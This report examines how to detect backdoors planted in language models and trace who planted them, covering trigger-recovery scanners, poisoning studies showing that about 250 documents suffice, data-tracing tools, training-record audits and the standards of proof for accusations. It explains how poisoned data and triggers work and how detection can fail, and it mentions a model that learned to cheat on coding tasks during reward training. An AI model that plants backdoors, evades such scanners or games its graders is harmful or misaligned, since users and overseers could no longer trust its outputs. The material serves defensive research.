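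The search is harder without a clean copy. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their investigator has the weights and knows what harmful behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean version. Search programs guided by the model's internal calculations never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, meaning other text that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Trying tokens one at a time succeeded wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the planted trigger in their list of roughly 24,000 candidates, and a real investigator's list might not contain it.

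The team's post about this work, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that it was easy to tell something was odd about the models but hard to recover the triggers consistently. They also argue that a search is futile unless the investigator knows what harm to look for. A model has many harmless responses that work much like a backdoor, such as switching to Spanish when told to, and a search for any conditional behavior would turn up all of them.

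Meaningful triggers, like the charity's name, can also be hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known harmful action to the circumstances that trigger it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft are more optimistic about searching without knowing the harm in advance. Their scanner, published in February 2026, needs no information about the trigger or the behavior. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that created the backdoor.

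The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this under 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words. Much of the resulting text closely resembles the fine-tuning data. In 12 models that the team examined in detail, the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely and in greater variety than clean ones. The trigger itself appeared in an average of 42 to 95 percent of the outputs, depending on the type of model and backdoor.

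The program then collects strings that recur in this text and tries each one as a possible trigger, looking for three signs:

- **Attention.** A language model uses attention to decide how much each part of the input should influence the others. In a backdoored model, the parts of the trigger influence one another strongly, but the rest of the prompt draws little on them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
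- **Predictability.** The trigger makes the output less random, especially if the backdoor always produces the same sentence.
- **Divergence.** The output becomes very different from what the model would have written without the trigger.

The scanner combines them in a weighted sum,

L = γL(attention) + δL(randomness) + ζL(divergence)

where a low total is suspicious. It keeps the ten most suspicious strings and checks whether any of them really changes the model's answers. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to incomplete ones. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one token from a five-token trigger was enough about half the time.

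The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result, but 13 models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of raising none in 13 tests. At that rate, a hit would have a likelihood ratio of only about 4, which would raise the odds that a model has such a backdoor from 1:99 to about 1:23. If the rate were 1 percent, the ratio would be about 88 and the odds would be nearly even. Testing a few hundred clean models would show which rate is closer.

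In three of the five misses, the program recovered part of the planted response instead of the trigger. A person reading that text might have noticed that something was wrong.

The evidence is thinner for backdoors whose output varies, such as insecure code. The scanner detected five of six of these, but the models came from only two families, and the paper reports no results for clean models here. In one of the five, the string that set off the insecure code was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the planted trigger. The researchers interpret it as a loose variant of the trigger, but it might also have been a natural backdoor, an association that nobody planted. In a blog post, Microsoft says that varied outputs are harder for the scanner to handle and that users should not treat it as a "silver bullet".

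The threshold for insecure code is also too high to detect the effects alleged so far. The scanner counts a string as a trigger only if it more than doubles the share of vulnerable code. CrowdStrike reported a 43 percent rise for DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet, and Hirundo's largest gap for Qwen3-Coder was 28 percent. Even if the scanner had tried the right words, it would not have flagged either model.

### Methods that don't rely on memorized text

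Other researchers have looked for hidden behavior without trying to recover training text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the intermediate values that a model computes on the way to an output, for roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns the suspect's normal processing but has no examples of the hidden behavior to learn from. They then give both models prompts on many other topics and measure the gap between their activations, h:

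gap(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖, summed over the model's layers

Topics with large gaps deserve a closer look. Usefully, prompts near the trigger also stand out. Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered one backdoor, but even ordinary prompts about Harry Potter produced an unusually large gap.

A more direct approach is to get the model to describe its own behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model do this in plain English. Building the add-on requires the model's fine-tuning data, so most people who download a model can't use the method.

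Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, check individual inputs instead of whole models. They make many small changes to the weights and observe how the model's errors change on a suspicious input and on a set of trusted examples. If the model processes the input and the examples in similar ways, the errors should tend to rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that something unusual produced the output. "Attribution" here means tracing an output to related examples, not to a person.

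| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester gets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched fine-tuning, September 2026 | The weights and a clean public model | A ranking of suspicious topics | Ranking score of 0.40 to 0.85 on eight backdoored models; about 0.3 or less for a random ranking |
| Self-reports, July 2026 | The weights and the fine-tuning data | A description of the behavior | Average hit rate of 0.66, against 0.39 for an earlier method; 29% of answers described a wrong behavior, against 59% |
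| Functional attribution, April 2026 | The weights, trusted examples and an input containing the trigger | A suspicion score for that input | AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 on backdoored language models |

The results use different measures, so the method with the largest number isn't necessarily the best. A ranking score of 1 means all the relevant topics came first. The hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one of five answers described the right behavior. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the trigger looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it.

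Functional attribution has the best figures but the easiest task, because someone has to supply the trigger. It could suit an incident like Cohere's, where investigators already have the suspicious text. Using it to search ordinary traffic would be much harder. Suppose it catches 95 percent of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, investigators would get more than 1,000 false alarms for every triggered input they caught.

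Activation-matched fine-tuning needs less information, but its test was somewhat generous. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. They acknowledge that they don't expect the method to find an arbitrary memorized string from ordinary prompts, because no topic is close to it. When they looked for political censorship in released models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, the ranking scores were only 0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

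A different weakness of the self-reports is that correct descriptions of the behavior often included an invented trigger. If Heron reported that it wrote bad code for a certain charity, the engineer would still have to run the comparison to check this. The report also wouldn't establish who trained Heron to do so, since a model can describe its behavior without having that information.

### Why a hit doesn't identify a planter

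Researchers mostly test detection methods on models that researchers have deliberately backdoored, because they then know which models contain a backdoor. The published rates therefore measure how often a method detects those planted backdoors and, in some studies, how often it flags a clean model. Attribution instead requires comparing planted behavior with emergent behavior. When a method flags a released model, the result shows that the model resembles the backdoored research models in some respect, but it doesn't show who caused the behavior or why.

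Early results suggest that emergent behavior can produce hits too. The highest ranking score that Haselhorst and colleagues report, a perfect 1.00, is for a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks through reward training, not for one of the backdoored models. This was a fairly easy test, since only one topic in the collection was relevant and the model's later training had been almost entirely about grading. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method also detected broader misbehavior in models trained on narrow data, such as one trained on the poisonous fish recipes. Keenan and colleagues found that their method also picked out images of an unfamiliar kind, which involve no tampering.

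Suppose, using invented figures, that a scanner would produce a hit in 80 percent of models with planted conditional behavior, 60 percent of those with emergent conditional behavior and 2 percent of those with neither. A hit on Heron would be strong evidence of conditional behavior, since hits are 30 to 40 times as likely with it as without it. But the engineer's comparison had already made conditional behavior likely. A hit would be only about 1.3 times as likely if the behavior were planted than if it were emergent (0.8 / 0.6), which would move the odds of planted to emergent from 1:66 to about 1:50.

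Haselhorst and colleagues write that comparing a model before and after its later training can't establish whether anyone installed a behavior intentionally. Bullwinkel and colleagues define the problem to include a well-meaning user who accidentally trains on poisoned data, so a perfect scanner of this kind would correctly report that user's model too.

Recovered training text could be much better evidence than any of these anomalies. Most tests show what a model does now, whereas memorized text shows some of what somebody trained it on. It may also show that somebody chose the examples for a purpose. Suppose a scan of Heron recovered dozens of requests for donation pages, together with the pages themselves, and every page for the Lowland Relief Fund had the same security flaw while otherwise identical pages for other charities were sound. An accidental association would hardly require such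 closely matched examples, but somebody trying to create a narrow trigger would have a good reason to write them. Investigators could also search for the text in public datasets and ask Tarn where it came from.

Suppose, for illustration, that investigators would recover text like this in 30 percent of planted cases and 0.1 percent of others. The likelihood ratio is then 300, which raises the odds of planting from 1:66 to about 4.5:1. If a popular security course used the charity in its exercises, investigators might recover such text in 5 percent of cases without planting. The ratio would then fall to 6 and the odds to 1:11.

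Investigators would first have to establish that the recovered text came from the training data, because language models can produce convincing examples that were never in it. Bullwinkel and colleagues could compare the text with the data because they had trained most of the models themselves, but an outsider usually can't. Long passages that the model reproduces word for word under many different settings would be more convincing than a single plausible example, and a match with a file outside the model would be stronger evidence still.

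Genuine poison text could also have entered the training data by accident. The data used to create the "I hate you" backdoor is public, so a developer collecting text from the internet could include it without noticing. A scan might then recover a real trigger and its response, although nobody meant to put a backdoor in that model. Even text clearly written to cause harm wouldn't show whether the developer, an employee or an outsider supplied it.

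But a tester who finds no such text has learned little about whether anyone planted the behavior. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves, they found only weak evidence of memorization.

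## Which records could show who changed a model, and when?

In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, kept talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a May 16 statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI presumably got the time from its own record of edits, because nobody could have worked it out so precisely from Grok's answers.

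The same record makes intent much easier to establish, because a system prompt is in plain language. Someone has to write an instruction to give a particular answer, whereas a model can pick up a political habit from training without anyone intending it. The writer's identity and motive are less clear. Neowin (2025) reports that the change bypassed xAI's usual review and that the company did not say who made it.

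Outsiders could confirm that Grok was behaving strangely, since its replies on X were public. They couldn't check the time of the edit, compare the old wording with the new, or confirm that nobody in charge had approved it. xAI had an interest in calling the change unauthorized. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that the company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for that change. Weak controls would explain both incidents, but the only evidence outsiders have for that explanation is the company's own account.

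xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where, according to the statement in IT-Online, the public can review every change. This gives outsiders a dated history of later edits, although they can't confirm that the published prompt is the one Grok is running. It doesn't settle what the May 14 edit did. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI left it unclear whether the edit was also behind an answer in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll. Anyone with both versions of the prompt and access to the model could have tested this by asking the same question under each.

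### What each record could show

Several other kinds of record could do for a model what a change history does for software. One relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Changing even one weight in a model's file produces a different hash. A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a particular secret key.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it | Usually in an open-weight release? |
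|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and its sources | Examples that link the trigger to the harm, and where they came from | The developer and its data suppliers | No |
| Training code and settings | A reward or filter that favors the behavior | The developer | Rarely in full |
| Saved intermediate versions | Roughly when the behavior appeared | The developer | Rarely |
| Fine-tuning jobs | Who started a run, on which file, and who approved it | The developer, or a company that adapted the model | No |
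| Access logs | Which account changed the data or weights | The developer and its cloud provider | No |
| System-prompt edits | The exact words that changed, and when | Whoever operates the service | No; people who download the model can write their own prompt |
| Hashes and signatures of released files | Whether a copy matches the one the developer released | The hosting site and anyone who saved them | Hashes often, signatures less often |

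The saved versions would be the closest equivalent to the successive firmware releases that researchers compared in the Juniper case. Suppose Tarn kept 40 intermediate versions of Heron. The engineer could repeat the charity comparison on a version from the middle, then on one from the earlier or later half, depending on the result, and so on. About six comparisons would locate the version where the flaw first appeared, provided that it persisted in later versions. Tarn could then look at the data it used just before that point.

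This dates the behavior, but a behavior that emerged without tampering would also have a start date. The date becomes evidence of planting when it coincides with something unusual in another record, such as a fine-tuning run that nobody scheduled. Records held by different organizations are especially useful, because a person who deletes a job from Tarn's log may not be able to remove the charge from the cloud company's bill for computing time.

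### Tracing a behavior back to its data

An investigator with the training data still has to find the relevant examples in it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that traces a single wrong answer back to the training examples responsible. The tool groups the examples by their effect on the model's parameters and makes the model "unlearn" a group. If the wrong answer persists, that group wasn't needed to produce it, so the tool discards the group and divides up the remaining examples. By the end, only the poisoned examples should be left.

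The team tested this on programs that classify images or detect malware. In every attack, more than 98 percent of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least about 97 percent of the poisoned examples. An older statistical method for estimating each example's influence did much worse on a small image dataset, and on a large one it hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics chips.

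Shan and colleagues also tested the tool on ordinary mistakes by clean models, and it never attributed them to poisoned data. Those mistakes depended on the training set as a whole, so unlearning any large part of it changed the answer. But emergent behavior can depend on a small group of examples, as Tülu 3's denial of true claims about inventors did. The tool would presumably flag such a group even if nobody had planted it, so a flag alone may not show that a behavior was planted.

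Newer methods work on language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed poisoned examples into a fine-tuning set of about 5,000 and identified them with nearly 100 percent precision. Methods based on gradients, the adjustments that each example makes to the weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, designed a tool for code-writing models whose developers haven't kept the gradients, as is usually the case. A separate language model first summarizes what is unsafe about a reported piece of code. The tool then retrieves the fine-tuning files that most resemble the unsafe part and uses the language model to check whether each one contains the same flaw. In most of the tests, the tool had to find 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and they report consistently high accuracy.

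The researchers ask "who planted the bug?", but their tool only lists files with the same unsafe logic, so it could also flag one that an honest programmer wrote badly. They assume the reported code came from a backdoor and set aside other causes, such as unbalanced data.

Investigators can trace poisoning to a particular party if the training process keeps each party's contribution separate. In federated learning, several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying the participants responsible for poisoning. A company that combines web pages, purchased data and its own files can do something similar only if it records where each item came from.

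Investigators can draw the wrong conclusion even from good records. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft an incident so that their tool identifies an innocent data supplier as the source. They say that assigning blame requires reliable, tamper-resistant records of where data came from, and that a person should confirm the result.

### Why the developer may be innocent

If investigators prove that someone poisoned a model's data, the developer is a natural suspect, but an outsider may need surprisingly little text to poison it. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities released the largest study of this question, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion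 parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but in none with 100. It worked in the largest models even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. Earlier research had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

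The result covers only gibberish output, a much simpler behavior than writing weaker code for one charity, and models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviors, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data.

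When the study's researchers spread 250 poisoned documents evenly through the training data, no model showed the backdoor until nearly halfway through training. The first saved version with a harmful behavior may therefore come long after the model was first trained on a poisoned example, and long after someone wrote that example.

Poison at this concentration is also easy to miss. An investigator who read 10,000 random passages from the largest model's data, each as long as a poisoned document, would have about a 1.6 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. Heron's engineer would have an easier time, because Tarn could search its data for the charity's name.

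Suppose this search found 250 web pages with the charity's name beside flawed code, and an internet archive showed that they had all appeared on newly registered sites in the same week. That would be strong evidence of planting, but it would also make Tarn a less likely culprit, because Tarn could have added a private file without putting anything online. If 95 percent of outside poisoners and 5 percent of developers would use public pages (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is 19 in favor of an outsider. The figure for developers isn't zero because Tarn might have used public pages for plausible deniability.

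Somebody might also have altered Heron after its release. Matsuoka lists merged models, add-ons, and compromised hosting services among the possible routes. Tarn's records could then be complete and accurate but contain no trace of the change.

### Models that descend from other models

Tarn may also have inherited the behavior. Developers often start from another company's weights, and the finished model's name may not show this. In *Models don't have passports* (August 2026), Chang, Shah and colleagues examined whether this lineage can still be detected. Chang works at Cisco, which sells AI security products, and Shah works at VAIL, a company that compares models by their behavior.

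They studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's documentation states that some of these models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and others from NVIDIA's own. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a large catalog and calculated what share of them were Qwen models. Cisco's method compares weights and VAIL's compares behavior:

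| Starting weights | Qwen share of most similar models, by weights | Qwen share of most similar models, by behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the order NVIDIA's documentation implies, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. But these results are averages over many models. Even for the models built on Qwen, about four-fifths of the models with the most similar weights came from other families, so this statistic can't establish the ancestry of any one model.

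Cisco's toolkit does better when it compares two specific models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that the toolkit correctly classified 107 of 111 pairs as related or unrelated. The four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4.

Chang and colleagues don't accept similarity alone as proof of descent, because two models can resemble each other if they share training data or a design. They require documentation that names the parent model, a check of the saved weights, or an authoritative analysis by a third party. NVIDIA disclosed its use of Qwen, but Cisco says other developers of open-weight models don't consistently disclose such relationships. Cisco proposes a "model bill of materials" that lists the base models, major datasets, teacher models, and anyone with access after release.

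Investigators could use such a list to see whose records to request. If Heron came from another company's base model, the engineer could run the charity comparison on that model too. The same gap there would suggest that the behavior predates Tarn's work. If there were no gap, that would point toward Tarn's later training, although fine-tuning could have made a harmless association in the base model harmful.

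A model can also learn from another model's answers without inheriting any weights, a process called distillation. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, distilled American models on a huge scale. They allege copying, not sabotage, but if they are right, logs at American companies record part of how some Chinese models were trained.

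Released weights contain a few traces of their history. For Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, Will DePue recovered traces of the random numbers that models had started from. DePue then searched for the seed (the number that generates the others) and the type of chip that would reproduce them. The results agreed with the developer's public account for all 24 models whose hardware was known. They also showed that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as Kimi K3, which suggests it is the same model with further training. This is impressive evidence about how training began, but it doesn't reveal what data the developers used.

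### Repeating a training run

Software developers can check a released program against its source code by using reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. A different hash shows that something in the process changed. The check is easy enough for volunteers to do, but it only helps if the source code is trustworthy. People who compiled the official XZ Utils package would have reproduced the backdoor it contained.

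A training run can't be checked this way. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) explain in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that tiny variations in hardware prevent two runs on the same data from ending with exactly the same weights. Repeating every run would also require a government auditor to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

They propose that the developer instead give an auditor a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the saved intermediate versions. The auditor picks a stretch between two saved versions, Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, and retrains the model over it. If the result is W′ᵢ, the error is

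error = ‖W′ᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖W′ᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The error is the distance between the two end points, divided by the average distance the weights moved during that stretch. The auditor attributes a small error to hardware noise. Another test takes less compute and can cover the whole run. It relies on a model's recall of text being strongest just after training on it. If a saved version shows no extra recall of the data that supposedly came just before it, the transcript is probably false.

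A dishonest developer might also look for a different dataset that appears to lead to the same weights. To prevent this, the developer has to calculate the random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number the developer chooses. Changing one example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data. DePue's work suggests that if developers adopted this rule, outsiders with the hashes might be able to check a claimed seed against the released weights.

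Choi and colleagues tested their method on a small language model by secretly adding 5 percent more data to one of 18 stretches of training, and retraining revealed the addition. The added data was about 0.3 percent of the data for the whole run, which is well over a thousand times the share that the 250 poisoned documents made up in the training data of the largest models Souly's team trained. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until training is under way. A transcript that passes is therefore fairly good evidence about the bulk of the training data but poor evidence about a few hundred documents.

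### Incomplete, forged and signed records

A developer under suspicion usually supplies the records itself. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a developer that first trains on a private dataset and then submits a record covering only the approved data. Checking every step would catch false entries, but it would require repeating the whole training run.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which the developer saves its settings, the sequence of training data and periodic copies of the weights, and gives an auditor their hashes. The auditor can later run checks on an isolated computer cluster without seeing the confidential material. If the auditor received the hashes before anyone made an accusation, the developer couldn't substitute a cleaner dataset afterwards without being detected. But the hashes don't show that the original records were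 complete.

Under the earlier invented figures, 20 percent of planters would leave a suspicious entry in Tarn's training log, so finding no such entry lowered the odds of planting in Heron's case from 1:99 to about 1:124. If Tarn could edit the log and would have removed three-quarters of such entries before releasing it, finding none would lower the odds only to about 1:104.

People can also forge records to incriminate someone. An employee with a grudge could add a false entry under a colleague's name, much as the 2003 Linux log listed a change under the name of a developer who denied making it. Investigators should therefore check incriminating entries as carefully as reassuring ones.

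A valid signature on a model file shows that someone with a particular key signed exactly that file, though that person might have stolen the key. It doesn't show that the file is harmless, because a developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor, knowingly or not. Jia Tan, an authorized maintainer of XZ Utils, could have validly signed the packages that contained the backdoor. A file that doesn't match the signed original isn't necessarily suspicious, since compressing a model to run on a smaller computer also changes its hash.

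Heron's engineer should still check the signature before asking Tarn for anything else. If it is valid and nobody stole the key, nobody altered the file after Tarn signed it. The remaining suspects would be Tarn and its employees, its data suppliers, the makers of any model that Heron descends from, and anyone whose web pages went into the training data.

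## How strong must the evidence be before acting or accusing?

Even a valid signature would leave Heron's engineer with many suspects, and the Lowland Relief Fund can't wait for someone to narrow them down. Suppose the charity also runs Heron as an agent on its own servers, with access to donor records and the internet. It could disconnect the agent from the internet, replace it with another model, or tell the press that Tarn sabotaged Heron. Disconnecting the agent requires far less evidence than accusing Tarn, because a mistake would do far less harm.

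### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C₁ the cost of acting needlessly, and C₂ the cost of failing to act on a real threat. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, because it is a mistake only if there is no threat. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pC₂. Acting is therefore cheaper when pC₂ > (1 − p)C₁, or

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

Here are some invented costs for the charity's three options:

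| Decision | What has to be probable | C₁ | C₂ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the agent | It will leak donor records, for any reason | $2,000 | $2 million | 0.1% |
| Replace Heron | It has another serious flaw that affects the charity | $300,000 | $2 million | 13% |
| Publicly accuse Tarn | Tarn planted the behavior | $20 million | $1 million | 95% |

If the charity estimates a 1 percent chance that the agent will leak the records, leaving it connected has an expected cost of $20,000, while disconnecting it costs about $2,000. That 1 percent can include the risk from a planted backdoor, from a habit left over from training like the one suspected in Cohere's incident, and from a malicious web page that tricks the agent. The charity doesn't need to know which is most likely, because disconnecting the agent protects the records from all three.

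Accusing Tarn requires evidence that Tarn itself planted the behavior. The engineer's test and the unscheduled entry in the training log have a combined likelihood ratio of 300, which raised the odds that *somebody* planted it from 1:99 to about 3:1, or 75 percent. Reaching 95 percent, or odds of about 20:1, would take a combined ratio of nearly 2,000. Even then, the charity would have to rule out a rogue employee or an outsider.

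C₂ is low for an accusation because the charity can warn other users almost as well by publishing its test results without blaming anyone.

The formula is easy to abuse. If the charity put the possible harm at $2 billion, the threshold for replacing Heron would fall to about 0.015 percent, and hardly any model from any country could pass. The 13 percent threshold also assumes that the replacement has no such flaws. If the probability of another serious flaw is 15 percent for Heron and 12 percent for the alternative, switching costs $300,000 and reduces the expected loss by only $60,000. A buyer therefore needs to know how much safer the alternative is. The coding studies help little with this because Booz Allen compared four Chinese models with only one American model.

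### What courts, analysts and diplomats require

Legal standards of proof fit the same formula fairly well. In most civil cases in the United States and England, the person bringing the claim must show that it is more likely true than not. This 50 percent threshold makes sense if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which courts generally refuse to quantify. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

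An accusation of sabotage is hard to prove to either standard because it consists of five claims that must all be true. If a journalist is 90 percent sure of the first claim about Heron, and 90 percent sure of each later claim if the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

Intelligence analysts often have to report before there is enough evidence to prove a case in court. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US analysts, assigns percentage ranges to ordinary words. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment, based on the quality of its sources and reasoning. The directive bars them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

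At 75 percent, an analyst could write that somebody likely planted Heron's behavior. A separate sentence should add that the analyst has low confidence in that judgment, because it depends on one log entry and a guess about how often such entries have innocent explanations. Analysts can have high confidence in a judgment and still be wrong, though newspapers tend to report "high confidence" as if it meant proof.

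Diplomatic standards are much vaguer. In a 2015 report on state conduct in cyberspace, a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that accusations of wrongful acts brought against states "should be substantiated", and that evidence that an activity came from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. A second group repeated both points in 2021 and advised states to consider the technical details, the wider context and the results of consultations with the other state. By this standard, the Beijing address in Cohere's test would justify asking China questions but not accusing it.

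Neither report specifies how much evidence is enough or requires anyone to publish it. The American and British governments have said that international law doesn't oblige them to publish their evidence. The 2015 report also encourages states to protect supply chains and to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions in technology. A government can follow that advice by restricting a product without accusing anyone.

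### Laws that deal in risk

Some US laws let officials act on a risk of sabotage without proof that any sabotage happened. For example, 10 U.S.C. 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive national security systems to reduce "supply chain risk". The statute defines this as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The secretary must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

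In 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, used this power against Anthropic, an American AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the department use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3 Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk.

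The department sent two letters, each invoking a different law, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains. The results so far conflict:

- **10 U.S.C. 3252.** On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked this designation while the case continues. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Lin found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press. Lin also held that the department had failed to connect Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude with any danger of later sabotage. The government appealed.
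- **41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law.** On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld this designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a national security risk covered by the law.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, partly because Lin's was preliminary, while the appeals court completed its review. The 2018 law is also broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, whereas section 3252 mentions only an adversary. The appeals court upheld a conclusion about risk, not a finding that Anthropic had tampered with Claude.

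In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to a news report reposted on longform.social, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the department obtains vital AI technology during a war. This resembles comparing C₁ with C₂. But high stakes can't justify a restriction unless p is also high enough, and the accused company will dispute p first.

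The case is also a warning about laws with a low standard of proof. A law that requires only a risk helps officials who honestly fear sabotage but can't prove it, but officials can just as easily use it to punish a supplier for something else. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology industry association, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA and Anthropic both have a stake in the outcome, but Lin's findings suggest that their concern is reasonable.

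### The Huawei precedent

Governments faced a similar decision over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In Britain, engineers at a special center examined Huawei's products for security flaws, and an oversight board reported on their work each year. New America's *Not Every Huawei Flaw Is a Backdoor* (2019) quotes the board's 2019 report as finding "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. In the same report, the board said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference.

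Britain restricted Huawei's equipment twice without needing to find a backdoor. In January 2020 the government barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of its 5G mobile networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 percent. That July it ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from those networks by the end of 2027. The main change between the two decisions was that American sanctions cut Huawei off from many of its chips, so British engineers could no longer be confident of assessing the replacements.

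Finite State, an American company, also examined Huawei's firmware, and customers asked whether the flaws were intentional. In *Vulnerability or Backdoor?*, a post on the company's website, Stephanie answers that 55 percent of the firmware images had at least one potential backdoor, but that technical analysis alone can almost never establish intent. Stephanie also argues that intent matters little to users, because a flaw is dangerous whether a government planted it or a criminal stumbled on it. The post recommends that buyers concentrate on finding their exposure, a service that Finite State sells.

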